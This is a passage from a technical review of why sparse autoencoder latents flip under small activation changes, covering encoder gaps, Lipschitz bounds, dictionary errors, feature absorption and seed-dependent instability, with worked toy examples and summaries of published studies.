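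Relative to the size of the change, the codes moved most when the image was slightly warped, less when it was moved towards a different image, and least under random noise. The 122 active atoms span only 16% of the 784 dimensions, so most random noise lies in directions that cannot change the code. If SAE dictionaries behave similarly, adding random noise to activations would make the codes look more stable than they are under real edits. Luther and Seung measured how far the values moved but did not count how many latents flipped.

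### The encoder gap

In Sulam, Muthukumar and Arora (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness of Supervised Sparse Coding*, a quantity called the encoder gap measures how close inactive latents are to switching on. It applies to L1 codes and, despite its name, has nothing to do with the amortization gap. Their objective halves the squared error, so their λ is half the λ used so far. If r is the residual left by the best code, every active atom has an inner product of exactly λ with r in absolute value. An inactive atom can have at most λ. The encoder gap is

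τ_s(h) = the (s + 1)th smallest value of λ − |dᵢ·r|

where s is at least the number of active latents. When s equals that number, the gap is the distance that the nearest inactive latent still has to cover.

Sulam and colleagues proved that if τ_s is greater than 2ν, no displacement of length ν can change the code by more than

ν / √(1 − η_s)

where η_s measures how much the dictionary can distort the lengths of codes with s active latents. A large gap keeps inactive latents off, but it does not keep active ones on. Guaranteeing an unchanged support also requires every active latent to have a value above this limit.

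The gap can be small, as the three-atom dictionary shows. For the activation (1, 0.8, 0) with λ = 0.1, the best code is (0.9, 0.7, 0) and the residual is (0.1, 0.1, 0). Atom 3 has an inner product of 0.084 with the residual, which leaves a gap of 0.016. The theorem therefore covers displacements of up to 0.008, but latent 3 doesn't switch on until the displacement reaches 0.02.

That is sooner than the 0.028 at which TopK changed its pair with the simplest encoder, even though the L1 code is exactly optimal. But the L1 flip is much smaller, because latent 3 rises gradually from zero, whereas TopK replaced one latent at 0.78 with another. Counting flips without considering their size would therefore rank the two methods in the wrong order for most purposes.

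Raising λ to 0.5 would move the L1 flip out to 0.1, but it would also shrink the two active values to 0.5 and 0.3. Sulam and colleagues describe the same trade-off. The gap cannot exceed λ, so it covers a displacement of at most λ/2, but a larger λ makes the codes less expressive. They used the gap to certify the predictions of a digit classifier with 256 atoms, with results comparable to those of randomised smoothing, a standard method that adds noise to the input.

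### Robustness experiments on iterative sparse coding

*Adversarial Noise Attacks of Deep Learning Architectures* (Romano, Aberdam and colleagues, 2018) compared one-pass and iterative inference under attack before SAEs became popular. It treats an ordinary feed-forward network as a series of one-step thresholding operations. The alternative network has the same number of parameters but solves an L1 problem at every layer. The paper's bounds favour the L1 network, which was also more robust on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 against an attack that takes one step along the sign of the gradient.

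*Architectural Adversarial Robustness* (2020) argues that feed-forward networks may amplify errors in their input, whereas iterative sparse coding can be provably insensitive to them. It adds that this benefit depends on the dictionary having low coherence. Trained SAE dictionaries don't meet this condition.

These comparisons concern the classifier's output, which can stay the same while the latents change. In the four-atom example, a classifier with equal weights on all four latents would give almost the same score before and after every latent flipped. In a 2020 study by Paiton and colleagues, a linear classifier on sparse codes withstood attacks better than a conventional network. Luther and Seung observe that Paiton and colleagues claimed robustness for the classifier's output, not for the code. They also note that attacks on the conventional network resemble noise, which has little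 effect on sparse codes.

### Lipschitz bounds for SAEs

Chaudhry and colleagues argue that the L1 objective gives an SAE's encoder an unstable target. As active atoms become more alike, the best code can change more rapidly with the activation, and a single linear step with weights of limited size cannot match that rate. They call the L1 code discontinuous, but where the code is unique it is continuous, and only its slope grows without limit.

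Their remedy is to add λ₂||z||² to the objective, along with L1 penalties that adapt to how active each latent is. They prove that with those penalties held fixed, the best code satisfies a Lipschitz bound, which limits how far it can move relative to the activation:

||z − z′|| ≤ ||h − h′|| / (2√(2λ₂))

The extra term discourages large opposing changes in similar latents. If the active atoms shrink a particular change in the code by a factor σ when decoded, the corresponding change in the activation normally changes the code by 1/σ times as much. With the extra term, this factor becomes σ/(σ² + 2λ₂), which stays finite as σ approaches zero.

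The bound is loose for Llama 3.1 8B, where λ₂ was 0.0001. The code could still move up to 35 times as far as the activation. For two atoms with an inner product of 0.98, this λ₂ would reduce the amplification only from 7.1 to 7.0. Raising λ₂ to 0.05 would reduce it to 1.2, but Chaudhry and colleagues warn that too large a λ₂ produces dense codes.

The bound also applies to the best code for the objective, not to the trained encoder's output. It limits how much latent values can change, but small latents can still flip. The experiments on Llama measured reconstruction, dead latents and coherence, not flips. With about 32 active latents, the new SAE lowered the coherence from 1.00 to 0.585, but it explained only 20% of the variance, compared with 51% for TopK.

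*Diagnosing and Fixing Latent Recovery in Sparse Autoencoders*, which Fumero presented at a workshop in April 2026, finds a source of error that remains even when the dictionary is correct and the reconstruction is exact. The paper's upper bound on the error in the latents depends on coherence and sparsity, while its lower bound comes from unstable interaction between the encoder and decoder. A training penalty that makes the latents more self-consistent improved their recovery on artificial and real data. This supports the view that the encoder contributes to errors in the code.

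### Which flips better inference could remove

A direct test would keep the trained decoder fixed, replace the encoder with a sparse-coding algorithm, and count flips over the same pairs of activations. No published study appears to have done this. The closest studies measure only the quality of the code for a single activation. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) keeps the trained decoder but replaces the encoder with a greedy algorithm, and treats the result as a practical upper bound on how well an encoder could reconstruct activations. Vafaii and colleagues report that when Sun and colleagues reduced amortization (the reliance on a learned encoder to compute codes) on Pythia-160M, the latents became more selective in targeted probes and generally scored higher when used to intervene on the model.

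Better inference should help most with weak features that occur alongside strong ones, because interference from the strong features can most easily raise an absent feature's score above a weak feature's. It cannot help when two sets of active features fit equally well, or when including a weak feature reduces the reconstruction error by barely more than the sparsity penalty it adds.

Refitting could separate these cases. If the encoder uses one support for h and a different one of the same size for h′, we can fit h′ by least squares with each support and compare the errors. In the three-atom example, when TopK replaces latent 2 with latent 3, the original pair still fits the displaced activation with a squared error of 0.0004, while the new pair has an error of 0.50. The encoder has made a mistake that a better search would avoid. In the four-atom example, the original pair has an error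 of 0.0001 after the displacement and the new pair has none. Both supports fit almost perfectly, so there is little reason to prefer either one, even with a better search over those atoms.

Near-duplicate atoms would cause many flips in the best sparse code itself, because a small displacement of the input is enough to switch the code from one atom to the other. A more thorough search would place the switch at exactly the right point but would not prevent it. Merging the two atoms would remove the flip.

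## Errors in the learned dictionary

A dictionary can cause flips if it has near-duplicate atoms or atoms that point in the wrong directions. Training rewards an SAE for accurate, sparse reconstructions, which do not require any atom to line up with a given feature. If no atom lines up with a feature, no inference method can give that feature its own latent.

An example with two features shows how an error in the dictionary can make a latent flip. Suppose feature 1 points along (1, 0) and feature 2 along (0, 1), so they don't interfere, but the SAE has learned atoms rotated by 30 degrees, (0.87, 0.5) and (−0.5, 0.87). These atoms are also at right angles, so with no sparsity penalty, a ReLU encoder whose weights equal the atoms returns the best non-negative code. When feature 1 has strength 1 and feature 2 has strength 0.55, latent 2 has a pre-activation of −0.02 and stays off. If feature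 1 weakens to 0.9, the pre-activation rises to 0.03 and latent 2 switches on, although feature 2 has not changed. There is no superposition or amortization gap in this example, so the flip must come from the error in the dictionary.

### Testing SAEs on new combinations of features

Barin Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) attribute SAE failures to learned dictionaries that "point in wrong directions" (*Compositional Sparse OOD*, the code release for *Stop Probing, Start Coding*). Their evidence comes mainly from artificial activations, built from 50 to 10,000 features in fewer dimensions. In most experiments, ten features are active at once, each at a random strength between 0 and 1.

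Whenever feature 1 is active in the training data, the other active features come from the first half of the list, whereas in the test data they come from the second half. The SAE was trained on every feature, but never on these combinations. If a latent has learned to track the features that usually accompany feature 1 instead of feature 1 itself, the test data should reveal this.

A linear classifier that learns a shortcut can fail on feature pairs it was not trained on. In one example, three features lie in a plane, 120 degrees apart, and the direction of feature 1 is twice as long as the other two. A classifier is trained to detect when feature 1 is stronger than 0.5, but it only sees features 1 and 2 together or features 2 and 3 together. It can be perfect on those pairs. When feature 1 appears with feature 3, however, it misses half of the cases it should detect, because its boundary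 accounts for feature 2's effect on the activation but not feature 3's.

### One dictionary, three ways to read it

To separate the encoder's errors from the dictionary's, Barin Pacela and colleagues kept each trained SAE's atoms fixed and computed codes with the SAE's own encoder, with FISTA (an accelerated iterative method) starting from zero, and with FISTA starting from the SAE's code. They also tested FISTA with the true feature directions as its dictionary, and DL-FISTA, which learns its own dictionary by alternating between finding codes with FISTA and adjusting the atoms to fit them.

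They scored each method by the average correlation between the true features and the latents matched to them:

| Dictionary | Inference method | Correlation with true features |
|---|---|---|
| Learned by the SAE | SAE encoder | about 0.15 to 0.4 |
| Learned by the SAE | FISTA from zero | about the same |
| Learned by the SAE | FISTA from the SAE's code | about the same |
| Learned by DL-FISTA | FISTA | about 0.75 to 0.95 |
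| True directions | FISTA | at least 0.95 |

FISTA with the true directions stayed at that level up to 10,000 features, and a classifier using its codes correctly classified about 97% of the new combinations. The activations therefore contained enough information to recover the features. Starting FISTA from the SAE's code made no difference after 100 steps, as expected, because the L1 objective is convex and both starting points lead to the same minimum. Stopping too early therefore does not explain why FISTA failed with the SAE's atoms.

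The atoms had about the right lengths but the wrong directions, and correcting their lengths did not help. More data did not help the SAEs either. With 100 features in 47 dimensions, DL-FISTA improved from about 0.5 with 100 training examples to 0.98 with 1,000. ReLU and TopK SAEs levelled off between 0.35 and 0.45 even with 100,000 examples, and JumpReLU SAEs fell from about 0.45 to below 0.1.

DL-FISTA's own score drops to about 0.3 at 10,000 features, so it is not a ready replacement for the SAEs. But it does about equally badly on familiar and new combinations, whereas the SAEs do worse on the new ones.

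### When the encoder still matters

The result is less clear-cut for TopK SAEs. Barin Pacela and colleagues also started DL-FISTA from an SAE's atoms. With 100 features, the TopK atoms began at a correlation of 0.87 on new combinations and reached 0.94 after five rounds of updates. Random atoms began at 0.30 and needed about 50 rounds to match them. With the same number of features, the TopK SAE's own encoder levelled off at 0.45 or below, even on familiar combinations. These figures come from separate experiments, but they suggest that FISTA roughly doubled the score with much the same atoms.

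That makes sense because those atoms were already good, with an average cosine of 0.93 with the true directions, while only about half of the latents that the encoder selected belonged to features that were present. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* is inconsistent about whether TopK keeps its advantage at scale. The text treats TopK as an exception that loses its advantage in larger problems, but a figure caption says that the TopK atoms stay above 0.9 at every size.

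The ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs, by contrast, were barely sparse. With 100 features, of which ten were active, they switched on about 90% of their latents. An SAE that switched on everything would be right about 10% of the time, and these were roughly as accurate. Their sparsity penalty was 0.0001, compared with 0.1 for FISTA. With 5,000 features, the best setting of FISTA's penalty raised the correlation from about 0.25 to 0.4 on the same atoms, but most of the gap to the true dictionary remained.

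The larger tests also had very little training data. With 5,000 features, ten active at a time, and 5,000 examples, each feature appears only about ten times. At that size, the atoms learned by SAEs and by DL-FISTA had cosines of only 0.2 to 0.35 with the true directions. On SynthSAEBench, with far more training data, the baseline SAE that Claude set out to improve had an average cosine of 0.78. The experiment in which more data failed to help SAEs covered only 100 features. These results therefore don't show that SAEs trained on hundreds of millions of activations have dictionaries as poor as those in the 5,000-feature test.

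In one further test, the encoder seems to be the main cause of the failure. Barin Pacela and colleagues returned to three features in a plane and gave the SAE's encoder an extra layer of 256 units. The SAE then recovered the features almost perfectly on the pairs in its training data, but it assigned every activation from the new pair to one of the training pairs. A more powerful encoder can apparently overfit to the combinations it was trained on. If the SAE also reconstructed the training pairs accurately, its atoms must have been close to the true directions, and FISTA should have been able to use them to find the new pair.

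The published versions of *Stop Probing, Start Coding* differ on its main conclusion. The abstract in the August 2026 conference proceedings states that the amortization gap "dominates all other error sources" and that inference on each input helps substantially even with an SAE's dictionary. The October 2026 revision identifies dictionary learning as the limiting factor, although an appendix still reports that FISTA consistently improved on the raw SAEs. The revision deserves more weight because it is based on controlled comparisons, but they don't show that swapping the encoder never helps.

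### Reconciling the two bottlenecks

O'Neill and colleagues had earlier called the SAE encoder "inherently insufficient" for accurate sparse inference. David Klindt is an author of both papers, which disagree less than they seem to. The earlier theorem does not measure how much the encoder's failures matter relative to a bad dictionary, and in the same paper's experiments, better inference helped more with the true dictionary than with the SAE's own atoms. Both studies are therefore consistent with the idea that better inference helps more once the atoms are good enough.

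The encoder may also cause some of the errors in the atoms. An SAE trains its encoder and decoder together, so the decoder learns from whatever codes the encoder produces, and a poor code can pull an atom in the wrong direction. That would explain why O'Neill and colleagues got a better dictionary with the multilayer perceptron they trained. A frozen-dictionary swap cannot detect this harm, because it replaces the encoder only after the atoms have been learned. The dictionary can therefore be the bottleneck in the finished SAE even if the encoder caused its errors.

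Results on language models are mixed. Reducing amortization helped Sun and colleagues on Pythia. But as Vafaii and colleagues point out, their grouped-encoder SAE did worse than a standard SAE on the same probing tasks on Gemma, even though it eliminated dead latents.

*Stop Probing, Start Coding* also compares SAEs with DL-FISTA on real activations, by training classifiers on their codes. The Pythia-70M test used dictionaries of 2,048 atoms, only 50,000 training tokens and eight text classification data sets. The Gemma 2 2B test used 16,384 atoms at layer 12. The differences between methods were small, and even large ones would be weak evidence about whether individual latents match features, because a classifier can do well even when they don't. In the artificial data with 10,000 features, a linear probe's outputs had an average correlation of 0.07 with the true features, yet its output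 for feature 1 ranked a positive example above a negative one about 93% of the time.

These tests all measure recovery, the hardest of them on new combinations of features, but none measures how often latents flip under small displacements. A badly aligned atom puts a latent's switching point in the wrong place, as in the rotated example. The latent's flips can then be misleading without being more frequent.

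### Feature absorption

Some dictionary errors cause flips directly. Feature absorption, for example, silences a general latent whenever a more specific one fires in its place. *A is for Absorption* demonstrates this with four orthogonal features in 50 dimensions and an SAE with one latent for each. When the features occur independently, the SAE recovers all four. When one feature (the child) occurs only alongside another (the parent), the SAE learns to switch off the parent's latent whenever the child is present.

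The paper proves that this lowers the training loss. Let p and c be the unit directions of the parent and child, and let δ be the degree of absorption, from 0 to 1:

| | Encoder weights | Atom |
|---|---|---|
| Parent's latent | p − δc | p |
| Child's latent | c | c + δp |

If both features are active at strength 1, the parent's latent has a value of 1 − δ and the child's has a value of 1. The reconstruction is (1 − δ)p + (c + δp) = p + c, which is exact for every δ. The average L1 penalty on the two latents is proportional to

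P(both) × (2 − δ) + P(parent alone)

so more absorption always costs less. In the toy experiment, the parent is active in 25% of examples and the child in 5%, which gives 0.30 without absorption and 0.25 with full absorption. (The combined atom has a length of √2 in this calculation. Scaling it to unit length raises the absorbed cost to 0.27, still below 0.30.)

Adding the child feature flips the parent's latent off. The two features do not overlap, so interference is not the cause. The reconstruction is perfect, and better inference over the same atoms would still leave the parent's latent off.

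The effect is more delicate when the parent's strength varies. The SAE then learns partial absorption, with these values in the toy experiment:

| Parent feature | Child feature | Parent's latent | Child's latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.22 | 1.27 |
| 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.12 | 1.27 |
| 0.75 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.26 |

The child's latent always contributes about 0.78 of the parent's direction, and the parent's latent supplies the rest. If the parent weakens from 0.80 to 0.75, its latent switches off, though the feature is still at three-quarters of its usual strength. Without the child, the same change would leave the parent's latent far from zero.

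Absorption does not require a perfect hierarchy. A weaker form appeared when the child feature occurred with the parent feature only 95% of the time. Absorption also appeared in a BatchTopK SAE, which has no L1 penalty, because using one latent for two features frees another to reduce the error elsewhere.

The "short" example comes from an SAE at layer 3 of Gemma 2 2B, whose main latent for words that start with S has an F1 score of 0.81. The atom for "short" has a cosine of only 0.12 with the S direction, about a fifth of the main latent's. But the "short" latent fires about five times as strongly as the main latent usually does, so it contributes a similar amount of the S direction. Switching off the "short" latent made the model much less confident about the word's first letter, but had no significant effect once the researchers had removed the S component from its atom. Replacing another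 S word with "short" can therefore flip the S latent even though the model still uses the information the latent is supposed to track.

Absorption was more common in wider and sparser SAEs. The measured rates are probably too low, because the test counts only cases where the main latent is completely off and a single other latent clearly takes over.

### Tying the encoder to the decoder

In the table of weights above, the parent's latent subtracts the child only in the encoder, and the child's latent includes the parent only in its atom. Tying the weights forces each latent to use the same vector for its encoder and its atom, so these mismatches can't occur. In the four-feature toy model, tying removes absorption completely. It also removes absorption with ten features in nine dimensions, where the directions have to overlap, though the reconstructions are then no longer exact.

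With a tied ReLU encoder, absorption increases reconstruction error. Suppose the child's atom still contains the parent in full, so that it points along p + c. When both features are active at strength 1, both latents respond, and the reconstruction is 2p + c, which counts the parent twice. The true directions would reconstruct p + c exactly, so training moves towards them.

Tied weights protect less against absorption when latents compete. With the same two atoms and a TopK rule that allows one active latent, the SAE selects the combined atom when both features are present and the parent's atom when the parent is alone, and both reconstructions are exact. If the atoms were the true directions, the SAE would have to leave out one feature whenever both were present, so training would favour absorption. Matching pursuit SAEs have tied weights by design, but they still showed absorption on Gemma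 2 2B. Tying the weights is a promising remedy for toy SAEs with a plain ReLU, but it does not remove the incentive to use fewer latents.

### Latents that depend on the training seed

Atoms can also vary with the random seed used to initialize an SAE's weights. Nelson and colleagues note that sparse codes are already ambiguous when the dictionary is fixed, and that learning the dictionary adds to this ambiguity. Two training runs can divide the same activations among different latents, with neither division obviously better.

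*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* measures how often latents reappear across 96 TopK SAEs trained on GPT-2 with the same data in the same order. A latent counts as reappearing in another SAE if that SAE's dictionary has an atom whose cosine similarity with the latent's own atom is at least 0.7. On average, a latent reappeared in about 75% of the other SAEs. About 52% of latents were stable, reappearing in at least 95% of the other SAEs, and about 10% were unstable, reappearing in no more than 5%. Extending training to 10 billion tokens reduced the unstable share only to about 8%.

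The unstable atoms still have structure as a group. They occupy fewer dimensions than the stable atoms, with an effective rank of 59 to 65% of the available dimensions, compared with about 80% for the stable ones. The main directions of the unstable atoms in one SAE also describe those in another SAE well, so SAEs from different runs appear to cover the same region but divide it into different atoms.

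An artificial data set with 100 features in 32 dimensions, 20 of them in a single plane, reproduces the pattern. SAEs recovered the other 80 features in nearly every run. Latents for the 20 features in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time, although different runs found similar subspaces for them. The researchers stress that this shows one way instability can arise and does not prove that it explains all unstable latents in GPT-2.

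The same geometry should make a sparse code fragile. Twenty directions spread evenly around a plane are only 18 degrees apart, so a small displacement can swap one for its neighbour. In GPT-2, however, the unstable region has several hundred dimensions, so its directions can spread out much more. Nobody has measured whether unstable latents flip more often than equally rare stable ones.

The activation rule affects how reproducible the atoms are:

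| SAE | Active latents | Variance explained | Unstable | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 62 | 83.3% | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 5.3% | 61.9% |
| TopK | 80 | 90.2% | 11.8% | 49.9% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 90.2% | 3.8% | 60.2% |

Raising k from 32 to 80 more than doubled the unstable share. This change in the atoms may partly explain why Huang and colleagues found less stability under paraphrase at larger k. The JumpReLU SAE explained as much variance as the larger TopK SAE and used slightly more latents, but its unstable share was about a third as large.

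Flips among unstable latents probably matter less to the reconstruction. Switching off a random sample of them changed it only slightly, while switching off a quarter as many stable latents damaged it far more. The labels of unstable latents also refer more often to word fragments and punctuation, and less often to phrases or broader meanings. Still, anyone reading the labels would see a different description of the input each time an unstable latent flipped.

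### Crowded atoms

Training dozens of SAEs to find reproducible latents takes a lot of compute. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, looked for signs of reproducibility within a single TopK SAE. The best sign was neighbour crowding, the average cosine between an atom and its ten nearest neighbours in the same dictionary. On Pythia-70M with k = 64, crowding alone ranked a stable latent above an unstable one 82% of the time, compared with 61% for how often a latent is active. Combining six such statistics raised the figure to 87%.

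Lim and colleagues found that crowded atoms reappeared across runs more often than isolated ones. They had expected the opposite, since a crowded region seems to leave more freedom in where to place each atom. Perhaps crowded regions contain important concepts that are represented by many atoms in every run, while some isolated atoms arise by chance from the initialisation.

The evidence suggests that crowded atoms reappear more often because of true matches, not simply because they have more near neighbours to match by mistake. Matched latents from different SAEs were active on the same tokens, with a median correlation of 0.90, and the agreement was strongest in the most crowded regions. When Lim and colleagues rotated one dictionary at random, which preserves its crowding but destroys any true matches, crowding no longer predicted reappearance.

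This is compatible with the finding that unstable atoms share a smaller subspace. Crowding concerns an atom's ten closest neighbours, whereas effective rank describes a whole set of atoms. A set can occupy fewer dimensions without its members being especially close to one another.

A latent that reappears in every training run may still be unstable on individual inputs. Absorption can recur in every run because it lowers the training loss, and crowded atoms may reappear across seeds yet still be easy to confuse on a single activation. Lim and colleagues found almost no correlation between when a latent is active and when its nearest neighbour is (a median of 0.03 or less), so neighbours seldom fire together. They may detect different things, or they may compete to represent the same thing. Paraphrasing the input could help distinguish these cases. If neighbours compete, then when a latent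 switches off, one of its ten nearest neighbours should switch on more often than chance would predict.
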